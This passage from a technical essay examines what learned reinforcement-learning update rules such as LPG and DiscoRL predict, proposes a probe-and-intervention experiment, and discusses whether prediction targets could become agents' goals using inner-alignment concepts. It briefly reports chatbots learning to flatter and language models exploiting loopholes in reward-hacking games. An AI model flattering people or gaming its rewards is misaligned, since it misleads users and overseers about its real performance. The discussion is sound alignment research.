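They did not attempt symbolic distillation on LPG. Their version had 19 inputs per step, so a window of 20 steps would have required 380 variables, and the number of possible expressions grows exponentially with expression size. They did distil LPG into other neural networks, including one with layers half as wide. On new games, agents trained by these copies did slightly better on average than agents trained by the original, though with more uncertainty. But the smaller network still produces targets for an undefined y, so matching the original's performance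 is not enough for a definition. The replacement also has to consist of terms with known meanings.

### Rules that are readable from the start

Another approach is to search for rules that are already expressions or code. *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2021) presents DQNReg, a loss found by evolutionary search that started from DQN:

L = δ² + kQ(s, a)

δ is the difference between the action value Q(s, a) and its usual target, and k is a constant. DQNReg matched or outperformed the baselines on almost all the training and test environments. *Policy Gradient RL Algorithms as Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2020) explains that the search assembles such losses from a short list of inputs, such as the state, action, reward, discount factor and network parameters.

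The loss is short enough that we can derive a definition of Q from it without a probe, even though an automatic search found the rule. The loss's slope with respect to Q is 2(Q − target) + k, which is 0 when Q equals the target minus k/2. Once tabular learning converges, Q is therefore the action value in a game where the reward at every step is lower by k/2. On the chain from A to B to C, with k = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the predictions converge to 0.675, 0.805 and 0.95, compared with 0.81, 0.9 and 1 under the ordinary target.

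Newer searches use language models to write entire update rules as code. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026) barred value bootstrapping and TD errors from their search to encourage unfamiliar rules. One of the two best rules they found, CG-FPD, learns a model of the environment, plans a few steps ahead in it and trains the policy to imitate the plans. It scored 248 on a swimming task, compared with 95 for PPO, but on HalfCheetah, a running task, it scored only about half as much as the best baseline.

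Because the rule was code, the researchers could add one clearly defined quantity, an ordinary TD value for the last state of each plan, and measure its effect. The best scores fell on all three tasks tested, for example from 241 to 195 on LunarLander, although results varied less between runs. The lack of a long-term value estimate was evidently not hurting CG-FPD's performance. Its code is not fully transparent, however, because the planner works on the internal states of a learned model, which also have no assigned meaning.

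*RLDISCOVER* (2026) describes a similar search that began from three standard algorithms. Independent searches found some of the same mechanisms, including value targets that change as training progresses. The meaning of a prediction trained on such targets also changes over time, but readers can see how in the code.

### Why DiscoRL's predictions are harder to replace

A formula for DPO's drift function takes two numbers and returns one, whereas a formula for ŷ in DiscoRL would have to return 600 numbers. On a 29-step trajectory, its inputs would include 17,400 entries of y, as well as z, the rewards, the policy and the lifetime state.

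Fitting a separate formula to each output would make the search smaller. *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for a mobile network controller, whose outputs describe independent choices, and enforces any constraints between them afterwards. The entries of ŷ are not independent, because they must sum to 1. Even if 600 separate formulas did fit, they might not show what the vector as a whole predicts.

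Bootstrapping also feeds errors in the formula back into later targets. If a formula sets every target 0.001 too high and the rule bootstraps from the next state with γ = 0.99, the predictions settle 0.001/(1 − 0.99) = 0.1 too high, a hundred times the original error. A formula that is very accurate on stored trajectories could therefore fail when agents learn from it.

The embedding can help with some of these problems. Goldie and colleagues suggested that symbolic distillation might work with more inputs if a neural network compressed them first. The embedding already compresses each y to one number, so a formula only has to reproduce that number to replace y as an input to the rule.

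### A proposed test for future policy entropy

The following protocol is a proposal, and no results for it exist yet. The hypothesis is that y in Disco103 carries the policy's discounted future entropy,

X(s) = (1 − γ)E[h₀ + γh₁ + γ²h₂ + …]

where h is the policy's scaled entropy at each step, as in the two-entry example. The hypothesis doesn't specify γ, so the experimenter would choose it using one group of agents and keep it fixed for all later tests.

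Asystemoffields, in *disco-103*, provides the released weights and a function that computes the targets from a trajectory and the rule's memory, so a researcher can change one input and recompute the targets. Luo found that a PyTorch implementation differed from the original by at most 0.002% on the same inputs. The 16 by 16 version of Catch is a good game to use because agents learned it within 174,000 steps but failed when y, z and p were not trained.

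We can start with a trained agent, freeze its shared layers and make copies with different fixed policies. Some copies act randomly when the ball is high, others when it is low. Disco103 then updates all the outputs except the policy, using the same frozen lifetime state for every copy, and we calculate the true X by simulating each policy. We train a linear probe on some copies and test it on copies with other policies. The probe should be linear so that it can be used on both y and its targets. If the loss makes each entry of y settle at the average of its targets, a linear readout of y equals the average readout of those targets.

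Three controls train the same probe on 600 random combinations of the shared signals, on y from copies that learned from an untrained meta-network, and on the copies' other outputs. A fourth shuffles the values of X among states with the same ball height within each copy. The shared signals are identical in all copies, so they carry no information about which policy is in use. If X is 0.2 on a screen under one policy and 0.8 under another, the best prediction from those signals is 0.5. A probe on y can do better only if the targets have put information about the policy into y.

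*The intervention.* Take a stored trajectory and, at a step k steps later, substitute a y that the agent produced in a similar state but from which the probe reads an X that is 0.1 higher. Recompute the target for the present step and apply the probe to it. In separate tests, raise the entropy of the later policy by 0.1, or the later reward by 0.1, while holding the other inputs fixed, including the advantages. If the rule builds something like a λ-return from entropies, these are the expected changes in the readout for γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.8:

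| Change at the later step | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X read from y, +0.1 | 0.0180 | 0.0048 | 0.0009 |
| Policy entropy, +0.1 | 0.0072 | 0.0019 | 0.0004 |
| Reward, +0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first row is 0.1 times the λ-return's weight on each later estimate, and the second is 0.1 × (1 − γ)(γλ)ᵏ. A learned rule may weight the steps differently, but higher entropy at a later step should still raise the readout, and the reward should not affect it.

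In the replacement test, new agents have an additional output u, trained with the hand-written target û = (1 − γ)h + γu′. A fitted curve converts u into the number the embedding would have produced from y, and the meta-network receives that number instead. The agents still train y, so it still affects their shared features, but the rule no longer uses it as an input. The test compares these agents with agents trained under the full rule and with agents whose embedding output is fixed at its mean. If the fixed-output agents learn as well as the full-rule agents, the game does not require information from y and the test is uninformative. If the fixed-output agents do worse than the full-rule agents but the agents with u do not, the formula has replaced the information the rule uses from y.

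The hypothesis would be refuted if the probe did no better on y than on the controls, or if raising later entropy left the readout unchanged. If the readout followed the reward but not the entropy, that would suggest that y predicts reward and that the probe relied on a correlation between the two. If the probe and the intervention succeeded but agents with u learned worse than agents with the full rule, y would probably encode both entropy and something else the rule uses. The next candidate could be a short-horizon value, which could be tested by fitting a new curve to both entropy and that value and repeating the replacement.

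## Whether prediction targets are goals of the agent

If the test showed that y in Disco103 predicts future policy entropy, agents might be seeking out situations where their own policy has high entropy, or they might only be predicting those situations while pursuing reward. Knowing what y predicts would not settle which, because an agent can predict something without trying to bring it about.

### Four kinds of objective

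People use the word "objective" for four different things in these systems.

| Objective | What it adjusts | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Environment reward | nothing by itself | the designer of the game or task |
| Return during discovery | the meta-network's parameters η | the reward, averaged over many agents and environments |
| Loss against the targets | the agent's parameters θ | the meta-network, plus hand-written targets for q and p in DiscoRL |
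| Goal of the trained agent | the agent's actions | whatever training happened to produce, if anything |

A goal in this sense is something the agent brings about in varied circumstances, changing its actions as needed. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) gives two more precise definitions. A mesa-objective is the criterion a trained system uses when it searches through possible actions or plans, so a system that does no such search has none. A behavioural objective is the reward function an observer would infer from the system's behaviour using perfect inverse reinforcement learning. Almost anything, even a bottle cap, can be described as optimising for behaving as it does, so a behavioural objective is only useful if it predicts what the system will do in new situations. In one of the paper's examples, an agent learns to reach doors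 in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to seek doors or to seek red things, and testing it in a maze with blue doors and other red objects would show which.

Hubinger and colleagues also distinguish two alignment problems. Outer alignment is the problem of matching the training criterion to what people want, and inner alignment is the problem of matching the mesa-objective to that criterion. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the criterion is expected return. LPG and DiscoRL add a step, because they train η to increase return and then train θ on a loss that η helps define. Hubinger and colleagues set this kind of meta-learning aside because its purpose is to produce an optimiser. They are more concerned with systems such as RL², where a network appears to learn new tasks through its internal memory, without any change to its parameters.

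Discovery does not improve outer alignment, because it takes each environment's reward as given. A better update rule helps agents get more reward, whether or not that reward reflects what the designer wanted. Designing good rewards for complex tasks is still an unsolved problem. For example, chatbots that learn from users' approval can learn to flatter. In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, language models trained with reinforcement learning on four games with deliberate loopholes often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

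### The argument that targets become goals

The argument for treating the targets as new inner goals has three premises:

- The update rule trains agents to match ŷ.
- Discovery favoured this matching only because it led to reward, so ŷ is a proxy for reward.
- A system trained on a proxy may come to pursue the proxy, even where it no longer leads to reward.

Evolution is the usual analogy. It selected people for reproductive success, but people care directly about food and company, which used to correlate with reproductive success. If learned targets worked the same way, an agent in an unfamiliar environment might pursue ŷ and neglect the reward.

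**Matching the targets.** The loss on y trains the agent's predictions to match the targets, but it doesn't train the agent's choice of actions. Suppose an agent can go left, where the target is the same on every visit, or right, where it is (0.9, 0.1) or (0.1, 0.9) equally often, as in the earlier example of a flat prediction. With the target first in the KL divergence, the best prediction still has an average loss of 0.37 on the right and 0 on the left, so an agent that acted to make its predictions accurate would always go left.

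LPG's prediction term does not push the agent toward predictable states. The term is the average of α_y∇KL(y ‖ ŷ) over the states the agent visited. Because the gradient is inside the average, it includes how θ changes y in those states but not how θ changes which states the agent visits. If the right side gives a reward and π̂ reflects that, the agent will go right despite the prediction error there. A meta-network could penalise unpredictable states by lowering π̂ there, but the pressure to avoid them would then come from the policy target.

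The premise that the prediction y was selected for its effect on reward is mostly correct, since the discovery objective has no term for accuracy. However, some of what y encodes may not have been selected for at all, because it doesn't affect return, and LPG's regularisers also shaped y to keep training stable.

The word "proxy" is more problematic, because a prediction can help agents earn reward without the predicted thing being a stand-in for reward. A forecast of a reward of −1 is as useful as a forecast of a reward of 1 if π̂ steers the agent away from the first and towards the second. Discovery selected ŷ and π̂ together, and only π̂ determines whether the agent should have more or less of what y predicts.

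**Proxies as goals.** The evidence for this premise comes from signals that a policy learns to increase. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how badly an agent can perform if its reward signal includes a little value. In the paper's example, the agent waits in a common state and at each step has a small probability ε of moving to an intermediate state with a reward of −1. There it can stay or continue to a final state with a large reward M, after which it returns to the common state.

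With ε = 0.01 and M = 20, a full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 19, or 0.19 per step. Suppose we raise the intermediate state's reward from −1 to 1 because that state leads to something good. The full cycle then earns 21/102 = 0.21 per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 1 per step. An agent that maximises the altered signal stays there forever, and its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of mixing between reward and value leads to this result if M is large enough and ε small enough.

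The agent maximised the altered signal, but it does not maximise ŷ. Researchers disagree about whether even reward becomes a goal of the agent trained on it. In 2022 the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that reward is not the optimisation target of such agents, a view that *Two notions of a goal* takes up. Reward makes the choices that led to it more likely, and it can do this even if the agent never represents reward or cares about it. *When is reward ever the optimization target* recounts that the writer gwern disagreed and held that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Gwern's position does not support treating ŷ's target as a goal, because it concerns the signal that drives the policy. If Turner is right, there is even less reason to call a target for a separate output a goal than to call reward one.

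### After updating stops

The main objection to the argument is that the policy and y are separate outputs. Once θ stops changing, deleting y or replacing it with random numbers would not affect how the agent chooses actions. Doing the same to a DQN agent's predictions would change its behaviour at once, because it picks the action with the highest predicted value.

Training on y may still have affected θ, through features shared with the policy and through earlier policy updates. But the finished agent no longer uses the targets. Hubinger and colleagues say more generally that, after training, an agent's actions no longer depend on the criterion that selected it.

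A mesa-objective would also require a search. DiscoRL's agents predict z and p for each possible action, but the design includes no planner that compares actions by these predictions. A large network could in principle learn to plan internally, but no published analysis of LPG or DiscoRL agents has found that they do. An agent that did plan would not necessarily use ŷ as its criterion.

### While updating continues

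The best reply is that the objection applies only to agents that have stopped learning. *Two notions of a goal* points out that learning and acting are separate when training has a cut-off but happen together in an agent that keeps learning. In such an agent, y continues to inform the policy target, as the blanking test on Ms Pacman indicated. A rule whose predictions tracked something other than reward could then steer the agent towards that other thing in a new environment.

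Suppose a rule computes the policy target as

π̂ = [r + γv(s′) − v(s)] + b[û − u]

where u is the discounted forecast of policy entropy from the two-entry example and b is a constant. During discovery, a high forecast might mostly mark places where the agent had not yet learned what to do. Going there would help it learn, and once it had learned, its policy would become decisive and the attraction would fade. A large b could therefore raise return in those environments.

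In a new environment, the agent comes to a fork. One branch leads to a reward of 1 on the following step, and the agent already acts decisively there. The other leads to an empty room where every action has the same effect and nothing ever pays. No action in the room is better than another, so the policy stays random and u stays at 1. With γ = 0.9, the two branches differ as follows:

| Step at the fork | From reward | From entropy | Total if b = 0.5 | Total if b = 2 |
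|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the reward | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Into the empty room | 0 | 0.9b | 0.45 | 1.8 |

The table leaves out terms that are the same for both steps. At b = 2, the agent learns from the rule to enter the room and give up the reward. It matches ŷ equally well on both branches, so even then it isn't trying to match ŷ. It learns to enter the room because of how π̂ uses the prediction.

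This version of the worry is more plausible than the original argument, but the meta-network's inputs limit what such a rule could favour. LPG's rule cannot learn to favour red objects in general, because it never receives the agent's observations. It could favour things that show up in its inputs, such as longer episodes or policies that spread probability over several actions. Jackson and colleagues suggest that y could also encode state visitation, and a rule that used this might push agents towards states they had rarely visited. Oh and colleagues warn that a discovered algorithm may pick up unintended bias from its training environments, though they expect this to be hard when reward is the only domain-specific information it receives.

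How π̂ combines successive predictions also matters. The ordinary TD error uses the difference in value between successive states, γv(s′) − v(s). An agent that stays in a state of value 10 with no reward gets 9.9 − 10 = −0.1 at γ = 0.99, so it gains nothing by staying near a good outcome. A rule that credited every visit to a high-value state would lack this protection and could reproduce the failure in Marklund and colleagues' example. One could test whether Disco103 uses a difference by raising the embedded predictions for two successive states by the same small amount. If π̂ hardly changed, the rule would be using something close to one.

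### What would show that predictions steer agents away from reward

A convincing experiment would need an environment, like the fork, in which actions that increase reward decrease the predicted quantity. Agents would need to sample both branches often enough to learn about the reward. The experimenter would then repeat the training with the embedded prediction fixed at its mean when the meta-network computes π̂. After training, the experimenter would freeze the agents and move them to new layouts.

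| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Low return and no consistent destination | the rule teaches badly in this environment |
| Agents reliably choose the room, but not when the prediction is fixed | the predictions steer learning away from reward |
| Frozen agents also find the room in new layouts | the agents have acquired a goal in the behavioural sense |

No one appears to have reported such a result for a learned update rule, or to have applied the inner alignment question to one in detail. Luo came closest when he changed the reward while Disco103 was training agents on Catch. In one test he reversed the reward's sign, so agents had to avoid the outcome they had learned to produce. They scored 0.997 before the change and 1.0 under the new reward by the end of the run. When he moved the reward instead, all 18 agents on the small grid passed 0.8 and averaged 1.0 over the last 300 updates.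 The average on the larger grid was 0.95.

These agents did not keep pursuing what had previously been rewarded. This is evidence against a rigid goal formed early in learning, but it does not test whether the agents pursue reward or what y predicts, because neither change put the two in conflict.

Slow adaptation would not have proved that an agent was still pursuing the old reward either. Luo also moved the reward for DQN agents, which learn from a store of past experience. With a store of 100,000 steps, they averaged 0.05 after the change. When Luo emptied the store at the moment of the change, they averaged 0.62, so old data caused much of the slow adaptation.

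Results on unfamiliar games provide some indirect evidence. In many Atari games, staying alive longer brings more points, so discovery on them could have produced a rule that favours long episodes. Such a rule would hurt performance on Acrobot, which gives the agent a negative reward for each step until it reaches the goal or the 500-step limit. In Gaspard's experiments, agents that learned Acrobot under Disco103 did almost as well as DQN, so any preference for long episodes was too weak to override the reward.

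The two GREMLIN agents that failed at Space Invaders scored far below agents that learned from the untrained rule, so they probably behaved badly in a consistent way. They might have been pursuing something other than points, or just repeating one useless action. Gaspard reports the failures as low returns, but telling these explanations apart would require recordings of the agents' play and of the targets they received.
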